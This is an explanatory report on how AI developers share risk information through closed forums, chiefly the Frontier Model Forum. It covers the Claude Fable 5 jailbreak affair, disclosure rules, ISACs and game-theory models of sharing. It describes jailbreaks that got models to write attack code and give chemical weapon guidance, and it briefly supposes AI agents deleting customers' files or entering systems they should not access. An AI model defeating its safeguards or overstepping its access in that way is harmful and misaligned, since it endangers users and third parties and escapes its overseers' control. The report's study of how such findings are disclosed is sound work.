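# Closed-door industry forums as channels for sharing information about AI risks

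## What is a closed-door forum on AI risk, and what is it meant to carry?

A closed-door forum is a standing body or meeting where selected organisations exchange information that outsiders cannot see. Other industries, including banking, have run such bodies since the late 1990s. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, began to organise their own in July 2023, when they launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). This non-profit has six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and runs a private channel for information about AI risks. Developers also talk in meetings whose participants agree not to quote one another, and over confidential lines to government agencies. Topics include ways to defeat a model's safeguards, the people who try to do so, dangerous abilities found in testing, and accidents.

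Events in June 2026 show the choices a company faces when it has a finding of this sort. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards against use in hacking. Researchers at Amazon, which builds its own models and is one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified a number of software flaws and in one case wrote code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's tests later showed that weaker models could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The finding therefore mattered to several companies, since rival models could already do what Anthropic had tried to block.

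Amazon first told Anthropic about the jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and that they referred him to the Treasury Secretary. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials to share a report and at least five other companies also called. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took the models offline for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

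Amazon could have sent a notice through the FMF, reaching Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI together, though not Moonshot. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the FMF, whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks, among other things (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Neither news account mentions the FMF, but someone may still have used it. Amazon could also have briefed its rivals one by one. Anthropic disclosed in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) that it had confidentially warned competitors about a flaw their models shared with its own.

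Someone outside the industry who finds a flaw has fewer ways to share it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe reward programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic whose non-disclosure terms cover everything a participant submits. The programmes leave it unclear whether the participant may warn a second affected company. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so whoever discovers a flaw common to many models has to notify each developer separately.

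### Four kinds of channel

Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) exchange information under a signed agreement that sets which subjects they may share and what recipients may do with the material. Each company decides whether to contribute. Most of the output stays among members; the FMF's *Progress Update* mentions collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols but gives no figures. The FMF also publishes general guidance.

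A private meeting needs much less formal structure. The convenor chooses the guests, everyone agrees beforehand to a rule about repeating what is said, and the output is what participants learn, sometimes along with a summary that names nobody. People often call all such meetings "off the record", but Chatham House, the London institute whose rule many of them adopt, uses that phrase only for events where it considers its own rule too lax.

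An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) collects security information from the companies in one industry, analyses it and sends it back out to them. The model began in the United States, where a presidential directive of May 1998 led the federal government to ask each critical infrastructure sector, such as energy or finance, to set one up. The first ISACs appeared in 1999. Infrastructure owners and operators establish them, usually as non-profits. According to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*, most can issue warnings and take incident reports around the clock, and some set a threat level for their sector. The National Council, formed in 2003 to link the ISACs, has 28 member organisations.

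AI developers have no such ISAC of their own. The 2025 federal AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, but *AI Integrity* (2026) objects that it would serve infrastructure sectors that use AI and leave out the companies that build frontier models. The paper proposes a single body for developers, data centre operators and national security agencies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also favours a dedicated centre, which would remove or aggregate sensitive details so that members could act on an alert without seeing how a rival's model works.

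The last kind of channel is between a company and a government body, which settle the terms between them. The output may be a test result, a briefing or early access to a model. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the FMF's director told a House subcommittee that many frontier developers have voluntary channels of this sort with the US government, including with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models. Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies were to design a voluntary scheme that would let them examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order also called for a clearinghouse with many participants, but it was meant to find and patch flaws in ordinary software,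 not to share jailbreaks.

Company promises about these government channels tend to be loosely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks for a policy under which it would "aim to" inform authorities of a serious unmitigated risk, with information that "may include" test results and mitigation plans. After the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic made a firmer commitment, to notify government counterparts quickly whenever it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse.

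### Rules about repeating what one hears

The Royal Institute of International Affairs, based at Chatham House, devised the Chatham House Rule in 1927. Under the rule, participants "are free to use the information received" but may not reveal who said it, whom the speaker works for, or who else attended. The institute refined the wording in 1992 and, according to Political Dictionary's *Chatham House Rule*, again in 2002. An older text, which Greater Wellington Regional Council (2009) in New Zealand has in its archive, also forbade participants to mention that the information came from a meeting of the institute, but the present wording does not. Enforcement depends on trust, and people who break the rule are usually not invited back.

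The Chatham House Rule lets participants share what was said but not who said it. This works well for candid opinions or embarrassing admissions, but poorly for a working jailbreak, because the Rule allows everyone in the room to pass the method on to anyone, as long as they leave out the names.

Security teams use a tool that works the other way round. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) attaches a label to a piece of information to show how far it may travel:

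- TLP:RED keeps it among the people in the original exchange.
- TLP:AMBER lets recipients share it, on a need-to-know basis, inside their own organisation and with its clients. The variant TLP:AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients.
- TLP:GREEN permits circulation in the wider professional community, short of publication.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

The *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* is a standard from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. It lets recipients share AMBER information with clients because clients may have to act to protect themselves. It also allows "organisation" to mean every member of a sharing body, so one AMBER notice could cover a single company or a whole ISAC, depending on how the sender uses the word.

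The labels have no legal force, according to the White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024), and they depend on people remembering to apply them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA asks people to put the label in an email's subject line, or in a pinned message that sets the default for a chat channel. According to CISA's *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023), listeners should treat a spoken remark as TLP:CLEAR if the speaker gives no label. If an engineer describes a jailbreak aloud and forgets the label, the protocol therefore allows listeners to share it with anyone.

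### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) distinguishes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response in its brief of 12 May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. People often use "sharing" and "reporting" interchangeably.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
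| Timing | Continuing, usually before harm | After a defined event, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Direction | Among several parties | One way, usually company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |
| Main actors | Companies, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

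Law or regulation usually requires reporting, while information sharing is usually voluntary. The Fable 5 case fits these categories only in part. Amazon's notice to Anthropic was information sharing, and the new filter that Anthropic trained to block the technique was incident response. Jassy's call to the Treasury Secretary resembled a report in that it went one way, from company to authority, but no rule required it and no threshold had triggered it.

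The scheme also covers near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) argues that many of them should go through voluntary channels rather than formal reporting, because broad mandates would bury regulators in minor reports and make companies wary of sharing early warnings. It adds that taking part in a forum should not itself trigger a duty to report. This makes some sense, since an engineer who expects a penalty will say less. But the companies that would have to file the reports fund the FMF, and an authority would learn of these near misses only if a company chose to mention them. The FMF would not help inform the authority, since it told a workshop two days later, in slides with the same title, that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

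### What there is to pass on

The FMF's agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A vulnerability is a flaw in a model or system that someone can exploit or that can cause failure. A useful report of one describes the attack method in enough detail for another company to test its own model. Information about threats covers who the attackers are, how they get in, and what traces they leave. A capability of concern is a model ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons. Sharing test results for these abilities may warn other developers of what their next model will be able to do.

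Forums can also carry information about accidents. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists incidents and near misses among the things developers could disclose to one another, so that other companies can avoid the same failures. The root cause is often the most valuable part of such a disclosure, but finding it takes time. A company may know within an hour that an AI agent has entered a system it should not have accessed, but need weeks to work out why.

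Two kinds of risk limit what any of these channels can carry. Information hazards are true facts that do damage merely by becoming known, such as a method for defeating safeguards against weapons research. Competitively sensitive information, such as prices, costs, plans and release dates, could help rivals coordinate instead of compete. American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without further inquiry (the per se rule) and judge others by their effects on competition (the rule of reason). Companies that want to share information safely therefore look for a safe harbour, a legal provision or official statement that protects defined conduct from liability or enforcement.

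Information about adversarial distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's outputs at scale against the provider's terms, is hard to classify as either safety or commercial information. Meserole argued that the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, which makes news of a copying campaign a safety matter. But it is also news about a competitor taking a company's product, and Meserole asked the government for clearer guidance on distillation in particular.

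### How to tell whether a channel works

A forum's effect on safety is better judged by whether specific information reached someone who could act on it in time, and whether they did. The forum's existence and the number of messages sent through it are weak evidence of safety. The Frontier Model Forum itself warns that a mechanism for receiving reports does not bring the capacity to act on them. How soon information must arrive depends on what it is. Word of a jailbreak has to arrive before attackers find the same trick, whereas a root cause is still useful months later if another company has yet to make the same mistake.

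In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a report to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI. It described a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, and included redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the only response was an automated reply. The report was specific and went to the address the company advertises, but there is no evidence that anyone who could fix the model read it.

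The Fable 5 finding did better on the early parts of the test and is harder to judge on the last. Amazon's researchers had a specific technique and within days told Anthropic, the one company able to block it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access at once. But Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, and a recipient that examines a warning and decides, for good reasons, that it can wait has not failed the test. The government did act, but the seriousness of the finding was disputed. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it.

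Part of the trouble was that the industry had no agreed scale for how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The version Anthropic proposed in June scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone else could find it.

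## Why would competitors tell one another about their own failures?

Amazon gave away little when it warned Anthropic about the Fable 5 jailbreak, since the flaw was in Anthropic's model. A company that finds a flaw in its own model has a harder choice. If it tells its rivals, they can use its findings to repair their own models, and they learn something embarrassing about it. Economists studied this problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was urging companies to tell one another about computer break-ins through ISACs, and much of their reasoning applies to AI developers.

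### Two models of when sharing pays

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each spend money to prevent a breach. Each can lower the other's risk by sharing some of its security knowledge. They assumed that sending the information costs nothing and that a breach at one firm brings the other no extra profit, both of which favour sharing. They made the second assumption to see what obstacles remained when a firm could not gain from a rival's misfortune.

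In the paper's model, two firms would each face lower total costs if they were forced to share security information, but neither shares anything when left to choose. A firm that receives good information cuts its own security budget, so it has less to share in return. Forced sharing may also lead firms to cut spending so far that breaches become more likely. In one numerical example, a firm that receives information lowers its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still comes out ahead because the savings outweigh the added risk. If a breach also harms outsiders, though, they are worse off, and the calculation ignores them.

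Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, model two firms that sell competing products, set their own prices and lose sales if news of a breach leaks out. Customers trust a firm more when they know it is learning from a competitor. If that gain in trust is large enough, both firms share some of their information but never all of it, and each shares more when the other does. Larger firms share more. Firms whose products are close substitutes also share more, because sharing strengthens the rival's sales, which gives the rival less reason to cut prices, and avoiding price cuts is worth most where competition is fierce. If customers react badly to the arrangement, neither firm shares at all. The incentive also weakens when shared knowledge lowers the rival's cost of serving each customer, because the rival can then undercut the firm that helped it.

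AI developers sell close substitutes and several are very large, so under this model they should share a good deal. But customers in the model respond to how much firms share, and in a closed-door forum they can see little more than the membership list. A developer could join, gain whatever trust comes with membership, and share almost nothing.

### What companies have done in practice

Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10% of respondents said their company notified an ISAC after a security incident, and about 48% said it notified no one.

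Phishing, in which criminals set up fake bank websites to steal passwords, provides a more direct test. Banks hire "take-down" firms to remove the sites, and each firm keeps its own list of them. According to Moran and Moore, in *The Phish Market Protocol*, these firms refused to exchange lists because they feared that rivals with poorer lists would free-ride or poach their clients. Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton had earlier compared six months of these lists and found that a firm could be unaware of up to 40% of the fake sites imitating its own clients, even though somebody else knew about them. Those sites stayed up about five days longer, according to *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post about the study on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper. The post estimates that the failure of just two firms to share their lists put an extra $326 million a year at risk.

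Antivirus companies also compete, yet they have exchanged samples of malicious code since the early 1990s, so rivalry alone cannot explain the silence. Eric Olson of the security company Cyveillance objected in a comment on the blog post that forced sharing would make the best take-down firms leave the business, because they would be giving away data that was expensive to collect. The objection has less force for AI developers, because they sell models and look for flaws to protect that product, whereas a take-down firm's list is a large part of what it sells.

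Moran and Moore proposed paying firms for their contributions. Their protocol uses cryptography to count how many useful addresses each firm supplies, without showing the supplier which ones the other firm needed, and it added an average delay of five seconds. A simple count would work less well for jailbreaks, because one serious technique may matter more than a hundred trivial ones. The severity scale that Anthropic has been developing with other companies might eventually provide a rough basis for pricing them.

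For *To share or not to share*, Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues surveyed individual members of the Swiss national ISAC in late 2017, and 262 of 424 replied. Members who expected useful information and help in return shared more often and responded more to other members' warnings. Those who found sharing laborious did less of both. Hope of a better reputation made no measurable difference. Because the survey relies on members' own reports at a single time, it cannot prove that expecting a return causes people to share. Many members were also not competitors, since they came from government, banking, energy, health and telecoms, so the survey is better evidence about reciprocity than about how rivals behave.

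### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show the incentives. Two AI labs each find one flaw per round that also affects the other's model. When a lab tells the other about its flaw, the other lab gains b = 3 and the teller loses c = 1 in staff time and embarrassment. Each lab gains 2 if both share and 0 if neither does. If only one shares, it loses 1 and the silent lab gains 3.

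If the labs interact only once, each does better by keeping quiet, because its payoff is 1 higher whatever the other lab does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each act sensibly on their own end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

If the rounds continue, sharing depends on d, the weight a lab gives to the next round compared with the present one, from 0 (it does not care about the next round) to 1 (it cares about both equally). Each lab shares until it catches the other withholding, and then stops for good. If withholding always comes to light, a lab that withholds saves 1 now and gives up 2 in every later round, a loss worth 2 × d/(1 − d) today. Sharing therefore holds when d is at least c/b, or 1/3, which does not require much patience.

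A lab can usually hide a flaw, though. Suppose the other lab notices withholding only 20% of the time, and call that chance p. The expected penalty shrinks by the same factor, and sharing holds only if

(b − c) × d × p ≥ c × (1 − d)

With these numbers the condition becomes 0.4d ≥ 1 − d, so d must be at least about 0.71. A lab that expects to be short of money next year, or expects the race to be over by then, may well have a lower d. Frequent exchanges help, since labs usually give more weight to next week than to next year.

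Rivalry between AI labs raises the cost of sharing. Suppose the sharer loses a quarter of a unit in business for every unit the other lab gains, which adds 0.75 to the cost. If the loss reached two thirds of a unit, sharing would cost as much as it could ever bring back, and the labs would not keep sharing however patient they were. Shared damage lowers the cost, because a disaster at one lab could bring public anger or hasty regulation down on all of them. Suppose that warning the other lab spares the sharer an expected 0.5 of such harm.

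| Case | Net cost of sharing | d needed if withholding is always noticed | d needed if it is noticed 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| With rivalry | 1.75 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| With shared damage | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| With both | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

If shared damage were large enough to cancel the cost entirely, a lab would warn its rival without expecting anything back.

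The nearest published model is in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016), which treats sharing among any number of firms as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that sufficiently patient firms can sustain nearly full disclosure if an outside monitor rates each firm's honesty, or if the firms pool their suspicions. Their monitor sometimes accuses an honest firm, which the example above rules out, but it catches concealment more than half the time, compared with 20% in the example. The penalties are also milder. When the monitor flags one of two firms, play can shift in the other's favour for a while without ending the exchange.

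*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how fast two AI firms develop their models rather than what they tell each other, but shared damage and detection matter there too. In its model, a disaster ends both firms' profits. Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, always racing at full speed is no longer a stable outcome, and each firm can hold back out of self-interest. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can temporarily hide its newest capabilities, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

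### Which failures a lab would share

This reasoning suggests that labs will share news of attacks by outsiders more readily than news of their own accidents. An attack is less embarrassing to disclose, and the warning is more useful to the other lab because the same attacker will probably try it next. Withholding news of an attack is also easier to notice, since a lab that later suffers the same attack can ask why nobody warned it. An accident inside a company, such as an AI agent deleting data it was supposed to protect, may leave no trace outside that company's own records.

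The limited evidence is consistent with developers sharing information about attacks more readily than about their own accidents. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, responsible developers keep detailed logs of their own systems' failures, but these logs remain siloed. The information-sharing promise that leading developers made to the White House in 2023, reproduced in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), explicitly covers dangerous capabilities and "attempts to circumvent safeguards". Accidents would have to be covered by the vaguer heading of trust and safety risks. The jailbreak collections mentioned in the Frontier Model Forum's progress update also fit this pattern.

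Companies have mixed reasons to share findings about dangerous capabilities. A warning that a new model can help design a pathogen protects everyone, but rivals also learn from it how advanced the model is. Companies are probably more willing to share such warnings when the harm would damage the whole industry, and harms differ greatly in this respect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens companies' reasons to prevent them. A biological attack that used any company's model would be a crisis for the whole industry, whereas sexual images made without the subject's consent seriously harm the victim but may not affect a rival lab at all. If so, companies will be more open about catastrophic misuse than about harms spread thinly over many people.

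Small closed groups should hold together better than large ones, although the arithmetic alone does not show this, because a larger group has more flaws to learn from, which makes membership more valuable. But members' discoveries overlap, so each newcomer adds less, while every additional recipient is another possible leak and another rival who benefits. Silence is also harder to notice among twenty companies than between two. If the chance of noticing it drops from 20% to 5%, the basic example requires d to be about 0.91. Ending the exchange to punish one silent member would hurt the other nineteen, so the threat is not very believable unless the group can expel or downgrade that member alone. However, the company most in need of a warning may be outside a small group.

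Anonymity has mixed effects for similar reasons. Taking companies' names off incident reports, as *AI Security Priorities* suggests, would lower the cost c but make it hard to tell who contributes. Suppose anonymity halves the cost to 0.5 but cuts the chance that a company's silence is noticed from 20% to 5%. The patience required would rise from 0.71 to 0.80. Anonymity would help only if somebody at the centre kept a private tally of who contributes.

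### What the example leaves out

Fear of the law could count as part of c, but unlike embarrassment, it doesn't fade just because two labs have learned to trust each other. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that developers worry good-faith information sharing might bring antitrust scrutiny. One investigation could cost a company more than years of useful warnings are worth. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) identifies fear of regulators as another reason companies keep quiet about AI incidents.

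Leaks are also rare but large, and a single leak can end a relationship. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how Next Generation Software Services, a security company, accused the government-sponsored reporting centre CERT in 2003 of passing its vulnerability reports to third parties, possibly including the company's competitors. The company cut its ties with CERT.

The example also assumes that every flaw is equally serious and that both labs are equally good at finding them. Real flaws vary, and a lab could keep up a good record by sharing minor ones and holding back a serious one. A leading lab may also tell the others more than it learns from them.

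Engineers at different labs may also be friends or former colleagues, and they can warn one another without waiting for their employers to work out whether sharing benefits them. Gordon and colleagues left such exchanges out of their model, calling them useful but "unpredictable and ephemeral". They were routine in the Swiss ISAC, where a member would post a short reply to a warning on the message board and then meet the person who had posted it, sometimes over lunch, to go through the details.

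## What has the Frontier Model Forum's agreement passed between its members?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 26 July 2023 and asked it to build a secure way for companies, governments and other interested parties to share information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six signed the agreement that opened the channel in March 2025. The FMF had spent the previous year working out with members' experts and lawyers what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. Only members could use the channel, so it fell short of the founders' mandate.

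Before the agreement existed, the FMF tried out briefings on work that members had already published, including OpenAI's reports on threats to its models and several jailbreaks from Anthropic, and it helped to notify researchers at the other companies. The reports and jailbreaks are the only items that the FMF traces to a particular member in its accounts of the channel.

Most of what outsiders know about how the channel has been used since then comes from the FMF itself, through a progress update in February 2026, a brief in May and testimony to Congress in June by its director, Chris Meserole.

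### What members may share and how they may use it

The FMF has not published the agreement. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) calls it a voluntary "side agreement", which suggests a contract separate from the terms of membership. If so, a company might be able to sign it without joining the FMF.

Members may share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The FMF's examples include jailbreaks, weapons, a model's ability to act autonomously, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted material in a model's training data.

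The agreement is narrower than the promise the same companies made to the White House in 2023, which also covered trust and safety risks. The Frontier Model Forum describes the agreement's purpose as managing risks to national security and public safety. If a company learned how people were getting its model to make sexual images of real individuals, it could perhaps share the technique as a jailbreak, but the agreement was not meant to address that harm. The agreement also has no separate category for accidents. If a malicious web page misled an AI agent into deleting a customer's files, a member could share the incident as a vulnerability, but an incident in which the agent deleted them through bad judgement alone fits less easily.

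Recipients may use what they learn for nine purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum set out in its May brief:

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve systems for spotting threats and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust training for safety, for example with synthetic data that closes a known gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures in advance |
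| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including staged attacks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attack methods |
| Safety research | Advance safety research and enable independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Inform internal policies, governance and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Improve systems that notice anomalies, unauthorised access or misuse |
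| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

Most of these entries are explicitly limited to safety and security. The safety research entry is the loosest, since it covers evaluations of a model's capabilities, which companies also run for commercial reasons. It would be hard to catch a member using a rival's test questions to make its own model more capable rather than safer, and the FMF has not described any audit.

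Under the entry on safety guidance, news that a rival's safeguards are weak could contribute to a decision by Google DeepMind to accept more risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the company's framework, its published policy on severe risks, allows it to justify releasing a model partly by comparing the added risk with what competitors have already released. Whether the agreement permits using shared information this way depends on how lawyers read "directly related to AI safety and security".

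None of the nine uses covers passing a warning to a customer, an outside researcher or a regulator. The unpublished text may deal with this elsewhere. By contrast, a recipient of an AMBER notice under the Traffic Light Protocol may tell clients who need to protect themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum says that its "legal and technical infrastructure" keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and ensures compliance with antitrust law, but it has not explained how. In its accounts, it does not say whether a lawyer checks each notice before it goes out, whether a sender can remain anonymous, how long recipients may keep the material, or what happens to a member that breaks the terms. It also does not say whether anyone tallies contributions, which would be easy with only six members.

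### What the FMF says members exchanged

In its progress update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had "successfully shared" information covered by the agreement, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Collections of jailbreaks are useful because a company can run them all against its own model and see which ones work.

Members also used the agreement to develop guidance on model outputs for dual-use prompts, and datasets for testing those outputs. Dual-use prompts are requests that could come from a legitimate researcher or from somebody planning harm, such as a question about how a virus spreads between hosts. Blocking known jailbreaks does not help because these prompts involve no trick, so each company has to decide how much its model should answer. The FMF said it hoped to release more about this work later in 2026. By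 the end of July, no title in its *Publications* mentioned dual-use prompts, although a 7 July brief on testing models in several languages dealt with the same biological and cyber dangers.

All these examples concern flaws and defences. The FMF has given no example of a warning about a particular attacker or about a dangerous ability that a member found in its own model. This fits the expectation that companies find it easier to talk about attacks than about what their next model can do, but it is weak evidence, because the FMF would keep quiet about a warning that a model can help build a weapon.

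In February, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) said that the shared information had "supported firms' efforts" to improve safety. In May, it said the information had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document names an improvement, so it is impossible to tell whether more had happened by May or whether the FMF had only chosen stronger wording.

The FMF has not published how many notices members have sent, how long members took to report a problem after finding it, or which companies changed anything as a result. It has never mentioned a member using the channel to report its own accident.

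The FMF has reasons to withhold some of this information. Meserole argued that channels should concentrate on "signal rather than volume", and a raw count would indeed mean little. In a group of six, even an anonymous description of an accident might identify the company involved. But the FMF could publish more informative figures without identifying anyone, such as the typical delay between a discovery and a notice, or the share of notices that led at least one recipient to change a safeguard. Those two figures would do much to show whether warnings arrive in time and whether recipients act on them. The public currently has to rely on the FMF's assurances on both points.

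Outside tests give some indirect evidence of what members have shared. In July 2026 the safety non-profit FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but an attacker could break those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and of Grok 4.5, from the non-member xAI, for under $300 each. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use.

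Google had been a member of the FMF for three years by then, so membership does not guarantee that a company has its peers' defences in place. The comparison is slightly unfair to Google, because Gemini 3.1 was among the leading models at the start of 2026, while Fable 5 came out in June. It also does not show whether Google never heard about the defences or heard about them and did not adopt them. If Google had heard about them, better sharing would not have helped much.

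### Have non-members joined?

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that it intended to try voluntary sharing with outside parties, beginning with other frontier AI companies. It also planned further channels linking industry, governments and others. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement to other developers and to explore sharing with government partners. In testimony in June, Meserole mentioned only the six members as parties to the agreement. The FMF's list of publications, whose latest entry dates from 31 July 2026, has no notice that a trial has begun. The FMF could be running one without announcing it, but there is no public evidence of this.

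The delay matters most for companies with dangerously capable models and weak safeguards. Judging by FAR.AI's results, xAI is an obvious candidate. Chinese developers such as Moonshot are also candidates, though a US forum that discusses Chinese copying of its members' models would have trouble accepting them as members.

Governments are also outside the agreement, although the Frontier Model Forum's page *FMF Information Sharing* still describes the mandate as a mechanism "between industry, civil society, and government". Officials may get the same information through a developer's own channel to a US agency, but civil society has no equivalent.

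Members also cooperate outside the agreement. Anthropic drafted its severity scale for jailbreaks with its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's strongest cyber models for defence. By November the FMF had proposed its own framework. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), it resembles CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws, and grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. This is the FMF's most recent known step, and it could make the private channel more useful by helping recipients see which notices need attention that day.

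### The adversarial distillation case

Adversarial distillation, the large-scale copying of a model by training on its outputs, is the only subject on which anyone other than the FMF has described members using the agreement to share information. The companies stepped up their public complaints about it in February 2026. On 12 February OpenAI wrote to the House committee on competition with China, and Google published a threat report that covered distillation. On 23 February Anthropic published an article on detecting and preventing it, and the FMF issued a brief on the subject.

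On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service. The story relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Two days after the original report, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, went further. It wrote in *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) that the companies had "announced plans" to share information about Chinese industrial espionage and would report publicly on what they found. The FMF's publications list has no such announcement. The original report cited anonymous sources and described an effort already under way, and its opening account gave the purpose as detection.

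Meserole gave a more modest account on 4 June, at a hearing transcribed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). When Representative Vince Fong asked about the spread of cheap Chinese models, Meserole said the gap between leading American and foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to perhaps 4–6, and linked this to distillation. He said the information needed to stop distillation was scattered among many companies, but that antitrust law had forced the FMF to take a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify it, and that the FMF had not discussed how to counter it at all.

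The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bloomberg's sources said that members shared information to detect copying. Meserole, who was under oath, did not deny that members had talked about identifying it. He denied only that they had talked about countering it, which might have meant, for example, agreeing to block the same accounts or to restrict access in the same way. The headline's claim that the companies would "combat" copying together therefore went beyond what the FMF was doing in June.

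Other differences are harder to settle. Meserole spoke only for the FMF, so the three companies may also have talked to each other directly. Sharing may have slowed after the press reported it. People close to the companies might have wanted to advertise a united front against Chinese copying, while Meserole was asking the government for clearer antitrust guidance and had reason to stress how much the lack of it was holding members back. Most likely, members cautiously exchanged some information about how to recognise distillation, and each company dealt with it alone.

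The agreement also does not clearly cover distillation. Distillation might count as a threat, since that category covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and a company that copies at scale may use false accounts. But the FMF does not name it in any of the three categories or the nine uses, and the May brief, written five weeks after the Bloomberg story, does not mention it.

The members' interests align closely on distillation. Each of them loses when an outsider copies its model, and a company that warns the others gives away little. If fear of embarrassment or free-riding were the main obstacle to sharing, distillation should be the easiest subject to share information about. That members still held back supports Meserole's claim that the legal risk is real to them. The companies also have an obvious commercial stake in the subject, which is presumably why their lawyers were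 nervous about it.

### How outsiders have scored companies' sharing

Two groups of researchers have tried to grade how well AI companies share information. Neither could see inside the FMF's channel.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the eight promises of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies, using only what each company had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 combinations separately. They agreed on 75.6% of them and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues. Four indicators concern information sharing:

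| Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 of 16 (56.3%) |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| Belongs to a forum or similar mechanism | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| That forum shares information on risks | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |

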